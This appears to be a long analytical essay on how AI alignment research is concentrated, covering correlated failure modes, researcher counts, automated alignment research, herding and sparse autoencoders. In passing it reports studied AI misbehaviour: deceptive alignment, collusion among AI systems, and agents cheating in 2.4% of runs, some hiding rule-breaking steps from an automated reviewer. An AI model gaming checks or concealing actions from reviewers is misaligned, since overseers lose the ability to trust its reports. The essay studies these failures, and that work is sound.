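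Researchers don't know which case they are in. Suppose a researcher thinks the chance of success under a true assumption is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, and is the same for both approaches. The separate assumption is then about 20 times as good. Joining the crowd becomes the better choice only if she is more than 96% sure that the chance is 0.1%, because her choice matters little when nearly every project is hopeless and much more when an untried approach might work. This holds only if both approaches are equally hard. If she has reason to think that others neglect an approach because it is much harder, she should compare its own odds with those of the crowd's approach.

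Each researcher should therefore still be risk neutral, provided that she is risk neutral about the field's result. She should maximise her marginal contribution, which is the difference she makes to the field's expected result given what everyone else is doing, and accept that she will probably fail. Choosing the project most likely to work, or the one that would look most valuable if she were the only person in the field, amounts to the same thing only when her project is independent of the others or further successes are worth as much as the first.

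This makes the advice to take long shots more demanding. In the easier case, the researcher who makes the larger contribution has a 99.8% chance of failing, compared with 99% for someone who joins the crowd. If the crowd's assumption is true, she may also spend years on a failed approach while her colleagues succeed.

### An argument among alignment researchers

In 2022, alignment researchers debated whether finance offers any lesson for choosing research approaches. Advocates of diversification argued that an individual can often do best by betting on the single approach with the highest expected value, because one person can specialise in only so many things. They said the field should not reason that way, because if it puts everything into one approach and that approach fails, the whole field fails. Their example was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and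 reward. Safety researchers had put a very large share of their effort into it, leaving few to work on other kinds of deep learning, which by then looked at least as promising.

An interpretability researcher replied that the analogy with finance was mistaken. Investors give up some expected return to reduce variance, but the researcher argued that people trying to prevent a catastrophe have no reason to care about variance as such and should maximise the expected reduction in risk. On this view, what matters is who is good at what and how much each extra person adds to an approach. Each new person may at first add more than the last, because research is hard to do alone, and later add less. The researcher was unsure when that change happens, and agreed that trying several approaches helps show which ones work.

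The critic is right that diversification needs some justification other than a dislike of variance. If each extra success were worth as much as the last, a field could reasonably put everyone on its best approach. But the critic also asks what extra people add, and the answer depends on correlation. People on a crowded approach add little because they mostly succeed when a colleague has succeeded too. Investors dislike variance for a similar reason, since a further dollar is worth less to someone who is already rich. A field that cares only about its chance of at least one success, and not about variance, will still diversify once its main approach is sufficiently crowded.

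The advocates of diversification are right that the field should not put everyone on one approach merely because it looks best. But their advice that each researcher choose the approach with the highest expected value needs an amendment. If everyone agrees on which approach is best and follows the advice, the field ends up making the single big bet that they warn against. The advice works if "highest expected value" means the highest marginal contribution, because the ranking then changes as people join. Their historical example is weaker than the general argument. That reinforcement learning turned out to be overstaffed doesn't show that the early researchers should have known it, although they could have found out by moving only a few more people to the alternative.

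The critic also suggested that alignment work might reduce the risk only once it is fully mature, and that getting it there might be very hard. The field might then do best to put all its effort into the approach that fits the most likely path to advanced AI. In that case, further output would be worth more when the field is doing well, so a positive correlation would raise a project's worth in the formula, which reverses the usual conclusion.

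Suppose safety requires two results, such as a way to detect deception and a way to train it out, and neither is useful without the other. Each project relies on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being true, and if it is true, the project has a 50% chance of working. If both projects share the assumption, they both succeed with probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%. If they rely on separate, independent assumptions, the probability is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, a tenth as high. Researchers whose results are only useful together should therefore make the same bet, and the case for diversifying applies between complete sets of such projects rather than within a set.

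### The same argument about altruists' money

Altruists had already debated a similar question about their savings. *Against much financial risk tolerance* offers a counterexample to what it calls the "small fish in a big pond" argument, that small donors can ignore financial risk. A billionaire whose ideal portfolio is 60% stocks and 40% bonds divides the money equally among 1,000 managers. If 999 of them hold that mix, the last one shouldn't put everything into stocks, even though she controls only a thousandth of the total. When her stocks do well, so do everyone else's, and the billionaire needs the extra money less.

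Donors to the same cause are in a similar position if they all invest in the same markets. The essay assumes that the philanthropist is risk neutral about the good she does, but she still has reason to be cautious with money, because how much good it can do depends on how much other donors have.

When other donors don't share a risk, however, a small donor should be willing to stake everything at slightly favourable odds, as on a coin flip that only she can bet on. The risk of founding a start-up is partly independent in this way, but start-ups also tend to rise and fall with the stock market, and more sharply. The essay argues that if donors with start-ups already supply as much market risk as the whole group should carry, those without one should hold only bonds. So a small participant doesn't need a balanced portfolio of her own. She can put everything into whatever the group has too little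 of, as a researcher does when she devotes her career to one neglected approach.

The essay and Christiano, who argued in 2013 that altruists should take more financial risk, largely agree about this rule. Christiano emphasised that if a cause's other donors invest too cautiously, a small donor should compensate by investing very riskily. But according to the essay, the altruists it addresses are probably already taking slightly too much risk, in which case its small-donor readers should be as cautious as possible. People who accept the same reasoning can choose opposite portfolios if they disagree about what everyone else holds and what the total portfolio should be.

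They can also disagree about how quickly extra money does less good as spending grows. In the comments on *Against much financial risk tolerance*, a staff member of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy cited an estimate that, for the charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, spending 10% more lowers the good another dollar does by about 3.8%. At that rate, doubling the budget would lower it by less than a quarter. The commenter argued that the decline is slower still across several causes, since a donor who has funded the best opportunities in one can move to the next. Another commenter argued that the needs of poor countries have little connection with share prices, which would make the covariance small as well.

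Alignment researchers have less of this protection. Once one method works, a second could lose far more than a quarter of its value, and a specialist in the second can't switch causes as easily as a donor can redirect money. A donor can also look up what shares and bonds other foundations hold. To apply the same rule, a researcher has to find out which assumptions her colleagues' projects depend on, and few projects list them.

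## How far alignment research rests on the same assumptions

Few projects list their assumptions, so other people have had to reconstruct them. Dung and Mai did this for seven techniques for preventing catastrophes from highly capable AI, asking which of seven conditions could make each one fail. They know of no earlier work devoted to this question.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Three of the techniques train a model on a supervisor's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI rates them against written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor at the task.

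In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AIs, which then learn from the combined result. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns in a model's internal activity that go with concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or suppress those patterns. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

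Dung and Mai call a condition a failure mode if it gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. One is that developers won't accept the "safety tax", the money or performance they must give up to make a system safe. A technique that works may go unused if it makes the product much worse. Another is early deceptive alignment, where a system learns during training to fake good behaviour until nobody can correct it. A third is bad generalisation, where a system that isn't faking behaves well in situations like those it trained on but dangerously in others.

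The remaining failure modes are extreme or sudden gains in capability, collusion between AI systems, tasks that are about as hard to check as to do, and emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in many other ways.

In the table, "yes" means that the technique is prone to the failure mode.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to check | Bad generalisation |
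|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

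Dung and Mai sort the techniques into three groups. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation require few resources and share almost all their failure modes, because all three rely on the standard method of training a large network on text and then adjusting it. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of those failure modes but require far more resources. Debate and representation engineering require a moderate amount and have largely different weaknesses, so Dung and Mai recommend more work on combining them.

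That recommendation depends on a point on which the paper contradicts itself. According to the discussion, early deception is the only one of debate's listed weaknesses that representation engineering shares. In the table and the detailed analysis, the two also share bad generalisation, since training against a model's internal signs of deception might only teach the model to deceive better. If the table is right, a developer who used both techniques would still be exposed to bad generalisation, the failure mode that six of the seven techniques share.

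Iterated amplification has a similar problem. The table does not list deception or collusion among its failure modes, but according to the text, AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. Counting them would give iterated amplification four failure modes instead of two, and it would look much less like a safe alternative to the techniques that require few resources.

Even a table without such conflicts would show only that techniques share failure conditions, not how strongly their failures are correlated. Suppose early deception has a 20% chance of occurring, and two techniques can fail only if it occurs. If each then fails 10% of the time, independently of the other, both fail in 0.2% of cases and the correlation between their failures is 0.08. If each fails 90% of the time, both fail in 16% of cases and the correlation is 0.88. The table would have "yes" for both techniques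 either way. It also gives every condition the same weight, however likely it is. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory and expect later evidence to change it.

Overlap among techniques is in turn only a proxy for overlap among research bets. A technique fails when a system that relies on it turns out to be unsafe, while a research project fails when its results make no difference. Two teams working on debate share every entry in the table's debate row, but one may get debate to work on large models while the other runs out of money. A project that studies why training generalises badly is most valuable if training does generalise badly, which is when six of the seven techniques are at risk of failing. Such a project is closer to insurance against the field's main weakness, although the table would suggest that it shares that weakness.

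### Counting agendas and people

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers far more of the field in much less depth. It sorts a year of public work into about 70 research agendas. According to its *Methodology* page, the reviewers made their best guess about which alignment problems from a list each agenda would help with if it succeeded. The totals for each problem appear in *Orthodox Problems*, and an agenda can count towards more than one.

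| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals misgeneralise outside training | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| The plans needed to prevent a catastrophe are too complex to understand | 0 |

Seven other problems have between one and eight agendas each. The top three account for 79 of the 128 labels, or 62%.

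Agendas aimed at the same problem can rest on different assumptions about how to solve it, so the research may be less concentrated than the counts suggest. More agendas address bad generalisation than any other problem, which is reassuring if it really is the most widely shared weakness. Some of the low counts reflect the review's scope. The reviewers left out policy, strategy and misuse, so they would have missed most work on stopping someone else from deploying an unsafe system. They describe the problem list as noncanonical and spent only about two hours on each entry.

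The counts also give an agenda with a handful of researchers the same weight as one with several hundred. The largest agenda by far is iterative alignment, in which developers repeatedly adjust a model by training on its outputs. Most large AI companies have teams that do this, and Arb Research puts the total at more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense". It estimates 100 to 200 for reverse-engineering neural networks, and between one and ten for studying how stories about AI affect systems trained on them.

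The review lists what iterative alignment takes for granted. Some of the claims concern the models:

- Language models don't seem very dangerous and might scale to general intelligence.
- They learn roughly human concepts.
- No separate goal-seeking process forms inside them, and they don't simulate characters with goals of their own.
- They find it hard to deceive people without practice.
- Perhaps their thoughts are partly readable.

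Others concern training and progress:

- Progress is generally smooth, and the relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment.
- Alignment is a superficial feature of a model.
- Noisy data still leave room for the model to learn what people really want.
- Training a model towards wanted behaviour also steers it away from unwanted behaviour.

The reviewers wrote this list, and many of the researchers doing the work would reject parts of it. Some of them test for deception because they don't assume it is hard. Still, a long list of plausible claims can be a weak foundation. Ten independent claims that are each 90% likely have only about a 35% chance of all being true. How much this matters depends on how many of the claims the work needs, which the reviewers don't try to estimate.

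In September 2025, a researcher listed 70 technical AI safety organisations with the equivalent of 645 full-time staff. The entries add up to 122 for interpretability (about 19%) and 18 for agent foundations (about 3%). Ten of those 18 were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has since moved from technical research to communications and policy. Excluding closed organisations leaves 8 of 620 in agent foundations, just over 1%.

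These shares are rough. The list has about a third of the people under "miscellaneous" and all 40 of its Anthropic researchers under interpretability, although Arb Research names a dozen other safety teams at Anthropic. Excluding Anthropic lowers the interpretability share to 14%.

Critics also pointed out that the list counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It misses academics and others who do similar work without the label, and one commenter suggested looking at Chinese research institutes. It also includes some staff who do other things, though one critic, who works on technical safety in academia, expected the undercount to be larger. The compiler agreed that the total was a proxy for the size of the field. The gap could be large, because Arb Research's figure for iterative alignment alone is more than 500 people, while the list includes only 15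 at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. If Arb Research's figure is closer to the truth, training today's models makes up much more of the field's work than the list suggests.

A 2026 count supports the critics. Its compilers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, and the model labelled 2,328 as AI safety. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the compilers could retrieve, only 150 had a link to a safety organisation or funder they tracked. Across all years, 28% of the safety papers were on interpretability, 20% on methods for training aligned behaviour, and 1% on agent foundations. Such conferences mostly attract experimental work, so the 1% probably understates how much theory people are doing.

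*A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events up to June 2026, shows that foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events between 2005 and 2013 to 6% from 2024 onwards. The early figure is based on nine events, and according to the dataset, the counts partly reflect how thoroughly each period was searched.

The same dataset has some of the best evidence that the field is varied. It records 24 new organisations in 2024, the most in any year. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* has since announced government funding that adds to the variety. But most of the new organisations that the dataset names work on interpretability, AI security, evaluations or monitoring a model's written reasoning, which are new agendas within the same paradigm. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found that in 2024 researchers already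 generally did not think that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

### The paradigm may be shared because it is right

A second paradigm has little to add if the first dangerous systems will almost certainly be neural networks, and the evidence has moved in that direction. Some of this debate took place in the comments on *PSA*, a June 2026 post arguing that few people work directly on aligning superintelligence. One commenter recalled that five years earlier, people assumed general AI would require fundamental insights into intelligence and hoped the same theory would show how to steer it. Developers instead made enormous progress with data, computing power and trial and error. The commenter thought abstract theory was in a slump because it is hard to see how it fits the systems people build. Someone replied that theory doesn't have to be separate from the current paradigm,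 since ARC's methods are meant for language models too.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic's language model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This rapid growth is strong evidence against some quite different kind of AI becoming dangerous first. The small share of alignment research devoted to agent foundations is therefore weak evidence of a mistake.

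But most projects assume more than that advanced AI will use neural networks. They also assume that methods that work on today's networks will keep working on far more capable ones, and experienced researchers disagree about whether they will. Geoffrey Irving helped develop RLHF and is chief scientist of Resolution, an alignment nonprofit that launched in June 2026. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that month, Irving said he expects a "phase shift" as models pass human level, which no current data can cover. He said he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, have disagreed about generalisation since 2018 or 2019.

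Irving's example comes from Sparrow, a DeepMind model of around 2022. Its developers had trained it to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. When they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. The interviewer objected that Sparrow was a weak model and that more capable ones should generalise better. Irving agreed that they might, but thought the companies were relying too heavily on better generalisation.

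One old model isn't enough to settle that question. But a researcher can be 95% sure that neural networks are the right paradigm to study and much less sure that good behaviour will carry over to superhuman systems. In that case, a second way of training neural networks that relies less on this generalisation could be more useful than a second paradigm.

### A threat model divided between professions

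The three most common problems in the Shallow Review are versions of the same threat model, in which a developer builds a system whose goals differ from what people intended, and its supervisors cannot tell or cannot correct it.

Other people are working on deliberate misuse and on reckless competitors who would ignore the research. The researcher who counted 645 technical workers also listed 489 full-time equivalents at 45 organisations for policy, governance and other non-technical work. That figure probably overstates the number doing directly relevant work, since a staff member at one listed centre guessed that perhaps a quarter of its 25 people did. Even so, alignment researchers who concentrate on misaligned AI may just be doing the part that suits their skills, and their shared threat model is a smaller problem for the world than for their own field.

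This defence is incomplete because governance researchers may fail to stop a competitor from deploying an unsafe system. Someone would then still need a safety method cheap enough for that competitor to want, and only technical researchers can supply one.

### Relying on AI to do the alignment research

Many alignment researchers don't expect to solve the whole problem themselves. They hope to align the next generation of AI systems well enough for those systems to help align their successors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes automating a growing share of the work as a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). In its version of the plan, people first build AI agents that can carry out experiments, and confirm that the agents aren't secretly pursuing goals of their own. The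 agents then help to assess each new generation. Finally, people hand over primary responsibility once agents are better than they are at every relevant task.

Alignment projects that otherwise have little in common can depend on the same theory of change. One team may train models to be honest, another may look for deception inside them, and a third may read their written reasoning, all to make the next model trustworthy enough to continue alignment research. If later models can't do that research safely, all three teams could meet their own goals without achieving the larger one.

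*PSA* says that many people are working this way and counts very few as working directly on superintelligence, including ARC, Resolution and parts of Google DeepMind. One commenter put the number doing direct alignment work at "probably a few hundred" and thought it would be a huge mistake to dismiss incremental progress, but agreed that investment had favoured incremental improvements over methods that would scale indefinitely. The commenter said part of the motivation is to align slightly superhuman systems first and work out the rest as AI advances. The two sides disagree about what counts as alignment research and how much the incremental work will help, but they largely agree that much of the field expects to improve its methods along the way.

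Bowkis and colleagues ask what could go wrong even if AI systems doing alignment research are not scheming to sabotage it. Some research tasks have no clear standard of success, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. For example, someone has to decide whether a model's performance on honesty tests is evidence of what it would do if it could cause serious harm. If developers train these systems to win human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

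Those errors could also be correlated, because a thousand AI researchers may be copies of one model, whereas two human research groups have different people with different training. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent naming a test for hidden goals "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test see what is being tested. If every copy did something similar, hundreds of separate experiments could wrongly suggest that a model was safe. A funder that spread its money across ten agendas could still have a single point of failure if the same model did the work in all of them.

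Some evidence about the parts of alignment that researchers can measure is encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems, including deception, flattery of users and vulnerability to prompts that bypass safety training. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and comparing scores on a shared leaderboard. For all ten problems, the model trained with the leading method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The benefits also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

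The experiment also compared the agents' methods with ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from about 150 scored attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

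The experiment supports half of the assumption, because it found that AI systems can already do useful alignment research when a reliable test shows whether a method worked. The harder half is that people can recognise good research when no such test exists, and the experiment was designed to avoid that problem. Even with clear tests, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including some runs in which agents hid a rule-breaking step from the automated reviewer.

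The argument that people share an assumption because it is true is weaker for automated alignment research than it was for neural networks, because researchers may simply see no alternative to automation. If AI companies automate the rest of AI research, people working without AI would have to solve alignment before that happens or risk falling behind. That is a good reason to try automating alignment research, but it doesn't make success more likely.

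Resolution's plans show how hard this dependence is to escape. It says that safety research at AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", and plans to spread its work across learning theory, game theory, scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves) and other areas. But it expects most of its impact to come from automating research, and says it isn't confident that this will work in time. Its agendas therefore vary but share a theory of change. Its partial answer is to use mathematical theory as well as experiments to catch false progress. If that works, its automated research would be less exposed to the errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

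### Relying on a few companies to use the results

Any safety method has to reach the companies building the most capable systems. Irving thinks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan some mixture of character training, scalable oversight and monitoring. Character training teaches a model a stable set of values or rules. In scalable oversight, models help supervise their own training as they become stronger. In monitoring, people and other systems watch for bad behaviour.

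Companies apply this plan differently. According to Irving, Anthropic's character training relies more on general virtues and explanations, with a few firm rules, while OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more weight on deferring to people. One company's approach could fail while another's works. Irving thinks the mixture could work, but he knows of no strong argument that it will be enough, and he argues that all of the companies' evidence comes from systems that aren't yet superintelligent.

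Researchers outside these companies depend on them in another way. Resolution says that none of the nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. Its own plan still involves persuading companies to change how they train models.

Judging by Dung and Mai's table, companies are least likely to adopt the approaches that would add the most variety. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the technical weaknesses of the cheaper methods, but they are the two techniques most likely to go unused because of their cost. Suppose an unusual method has a 50% chance of working and a 20% chance of being adopted. Its chance of helping is then 10%. Further technical research could raise that to 20% at most, while increasing the chance of adoption to 50% would raise it to 25%.

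Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed than private companies to pursue Scientist AI or iterated amplification, because they would face less pressure to keep up with competitors. They also call for political action to make developers more willing and able to pay for safety. Either way, the use of an expensive method would not depend on a leading company choosing to accept the cost.

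## Why researchers crowd into the same ambitious projects

Researchers may concentrate on one approach through reasoned agreement, where each has looked at the evidence and come to the same view. If a hundred people judged an approach separately and all favoured it, the approach is probably promising. Researchers are herding when they choose a project because others chose it, beyond what their own evidence supports. If 98 of those hundred people simply followed the first two, their choices add almost nothing to what the first two knew.

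The number of researchers working on an approach doesn't show whether they reasoned their way to it or copied one another. One way to tell is to ask them privately for their estimates of its chances, before they hear anyone else's. If they reasoned their way to it, their private estimates should match what they work on. Another way is to watch what happens when a prominent researcher changes direction without publishing anything new. If researchers are herding, we would expect newcomers to follow anyway. Agreement between groups with no contact would rule out copying, but it wouldn't show that the groups were right. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately and still made many of the same mistakes.

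In AE Studio's 2024 survey, the closest thing alignment has to the first test, researchers generally thought that existing agendas left gaps. People who doubt how research effort is distributed but still work on popular approaches presumably have some reason other than thinking the distribution is right. They may be herding, or they may just have the skills for a popular approach and not for a neglected one.

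### How sensible people copy a mistake

Two 1992 papers showed that people can herd even when none of them is foolish or timid: Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

Suppose exactly one of two approaches, A and B, will work, and at first each is equally likely to be it. Each researcher has a hunch from her own reading and experiments, and hunches are right two thirds of the time. The researchers choose one after another, and each sees the earlier choices but not the hunches behind them.

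1. The first researcher has only her hunch. Say it favours A, so she chooses A.
2. The second can work out the first one's hunch from her choice. If her own also favours A, she chooses A. If it favours B, the two hunches cancel out, and she follows her own.
3. If the first two both chose A, the third knows that both their hunches favoured A. Even if hers favours B, she is outnumbered two to one, so she chooses A.
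4. The fourth knows that the third would have chosen A whatever her hunch was, so the third choice carries no information. She is in the same position as the third researcher, and so is everyone after her.

This is an information cascade, and it starts as soon as one approach has two more supporters than the other. The first two researchers both choose the right approach with probability 4/9 and the wrong one with probability 1/9. Otherwise they split, and the next two start afresh. The field therefore settles on the wrong approach 20% of the time, however many people join it. A single researcher who followed her own hunch would be wrong 33% of the time, so the crowd does only slightly better. If 100 researchers had pooled their hunches and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong about 0.03% of the time.

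Banerjee gives a starker example, in which a hundred people choose between restaurants A and B. Common knowledge very slightly favours A. Ninety-nine people have private information that B is better, but the one person whose information favours A happens to choose first and goes there. The second person's information cancels out the first person's, so she relies on common knowledge and also chooses A. Everyone else follows, even though the group's combined information overwhelmingly favours B.

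Cascades are also fragile. In the example with two approaches, a single public result in favour of B, no stronger than one researcher's hunch, cuts A's lead to one. For the next researcher whose hunch favours B, the evidence is then tied, so she follows her hunch, and choices reveal people's hunches again. Unlike diners, researchers also publish their reasons, which ought to make cascades rarer in science. This helps less with newcomers who can't yet judge the reasons and mainly see where respected people are working.

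Research differs from the restaurant example because a researcher's marginal contribution falls as more people work on the same approach, while a meal is about as good however many others order it. Suppose each person on the right approach has a 10% chance of success, and one success is enough. A researcher whose hunch favours B, but who has seen A take the lead, should think A is right with probability 2/3. Once seven people are working on A and nobody on B, joining them adds 2/3 × 0.1 × 0.9^7, or about 3.2 percentage points, to the chance of success. Starting on B adds 1/3 × 0.1, or about 3.3 points. So the eighth researcher should work on B if her hunch favours it, even though she is correct to infer from the crowd that A is more likely to be right.

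### Failing in company

Researchers may also choose the same projects to protect their careers. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argued that investment managers may copy each other to protect their reputations, even when their own information favors a different choice.

A version for researchers might go as follows. Half of all researchers are able. Able researchers read the evidence the same way, and they pick the right one of two approaches 80% of the time. The others guess, each on her own. A funder can't tell who is who, but sees two researchers choose and later learns which approach was right. If the funder takes both choices as honest, the chance that the second researcher is able, which started at 50%, becomes:

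| | Chose the same as the first | Chose differently |
|---|---|---|
| Her approach was right | 65% | 53% |
| Her approach was wrong | 46% | 13% |

A researcher who cares about her next grant has a reason to copy her colleague, whatever her own hunch. If they both fail, her reputation hardly suffers, because able people all make the same mistake when the evidence is misleading, but if she fails alone, she looks like someone who was guessing. She also gets less credit for being right if she was right alone.

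The result depends on able researchers thinking alike. If their judgements were independent, the funder's estimate after a researcher's failure would be 29% whether she failed alone or with others. So funders who expect good researchers to converge give them a reason to converge. Scientists also get credit for being first, which works against this convergence.

Reputational incentives affect even an altruist who thinks it doesn't matter who succeeds, because she needs funding and colleagues to do any good. It is hard to say how strong these incentives are in alignment without knowing what researchers would choose if their funding were secure.

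### Mentors and visible progress

New researchers usually learn the field from a mentor. Many enter through MATS, a training programme that pairs them with established researchers, and the Google DeepMind interpretability team supervised several of the projects that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents as examples of good research. Mentors teach best what they already know, and beginners who defer to them probably choose better than they would alone. But if ten mentors each supervise ten people who take their advice, the hundred project choices reflect little more than the judgement of ten people.

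John Wentworth's 2024 post *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It* gives an explanation that doesn't depend on researchers copying each other. Wentworth thinks most AI safety researchers are "streetlighting", like the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another area. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep funding him, although nobody can easily measure whether his work will matter.

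The effect can grow large over a few years, even if no one looks at what anyone else is doing. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one, and each year half of those remaining on the hard problem give up, compared with a tenth of those on the easy one. After three years, about 85% of the people remaining work on the easy problem.

Wentworth adds two other mechanisms. Many newcomers glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to approach it, and switch to something easier, which they then justify. And a company that wants to build advanced AI quickly will tend to endorse whichever account of the risks is compatible with doing so. Wentworth blames recruitment through effective altruism student groups, which he thinks mostly supply people without the technical background to make progress on the core problems. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of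 a physics postdoc and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

The post offers stories but no data. It assumes that most of the field is streetlighting and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. It also concedes that, on the selection model, the easy problems could happen to be the right ones. Separation from the existing field might well reduce the pressure to conform to it, but a group of physicists with similar training could easily form a herd of its own.

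One alignment researcher said that people choose interpretability because they can make progress there, in reply to a suggestion that it was popular because it helps companies build more capable models. Interpretability offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, while many other directions that might help with superhuman systems are miserable to work on. Others pointed out that interpretability also teaches skills that well-paid machine-learning jobs require, and that AI companies know how to evaluate it. Someone else wondered whether people drifted towards interpretability because they already liked machine-learning engineering.

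Being able to make progress on a project is a legitimate reason to choose it. A researcher who has no idea how to approach a problem is unlikely to solve it, which lowers her marginal contribution even if few others are trying. But the progress has to be towards something that matters, and the researcher who gave this defence also often argues that more people should work on problems with poor feedback.

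### Whether AI tools narrow the choice

Researchers increasingly use the same AI tools, which could lead them to similar projects even if they never communicate. The largest study of this question, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), used a language model to find the papers that relied on AI methods among 41.3 million published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

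To measure variety, Hao and colleagues placed papers on a map where similar topics lie close together, and compared how much of the map different samples covered. AI-assisted papers covered 4.63% less than other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about two hundred subfields. AI use was also associated with 22% less engagement between scientists in follow-on work. A topic's existing popularity and its priority among funders had almost nothing to do with where scientists adopted AI, but the availability of data seemed to matter a great deal.

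A gap of under 5% is modest, and only 0.75% of the papers used AI. The comparison therefore shows that this minority was narrower, but can't by itself show that science as a whole has narrowed. Most of the AI was conventional machine learning, with only preliminary evidence on language models. The study also leaves out computer science, where most alignment research takes place. The mechanism carries over best to alignment research, since individual scientists did well by using AI where data were plentiful and so gathered there.

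Alignment has its own data-rich areas, namely problems with a reliable test. The automated researchers that Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied did well on such problems. If AI lets people do that kind of work with a tenth of the effort but helps little with the rest, the kind of selection Wentworth describes will become stronger.

A tool can also draw people to neglected topics. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold2, which in 2021 suddenly gave biologists predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins. Basic research on proteins without a previously known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to proteins with one. They found no such shift so far in early drug development. AlphaFold2 drew researchers to the neglected proteins by supplying information that had been missing. An AI tool that made theoretical alignment work much easier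 to check could draw researchers to that work too.

Language models may also narrow research by suggesting the same ideas to everyone. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a model generate 4,000 ideas on one topic in language processing, and all but about 200 were near-duplicates. Models have improved a lot since then, and researchers still decide which ideas to pursue. But a thousand people who ask the same model what to work on could get many of the same answers. Switching to another company's model might help less than they expect, because Bugaud found that models from different families often fail on the same questions.

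### Sparse autoencoders

The recent history of interpretability shows how researchers crowd into one method and what happens when it disappoints. For years, many researchers believed that individual neurons were mostly unreadable, because a single neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as an overlapping combination of neurons.

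A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network designed to undo the overlap. It represents the first network's internal activity using a much larger set of units, called latents, and then rebuilds the original activity from them. Training allows only a few latents to be active at once. Researchers hope each latent will then stand for one readable concept, or feature.

In October 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* presented early results of this kind as part of "one of our longest-term research bets on AI safety". Anthropic hoped the method would eventually let people monitor and steer a model's behaviour from the inside. Other groups followed, and at one point the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them.

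For a while, researchers struggled to tell whether the work was succeeding. They compared SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt a network's activity with a given number of active latents. They could improve that score, but nobody knew how good it had to be for an SAE to be useful. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in the 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he had learned little in the first half of 2024.

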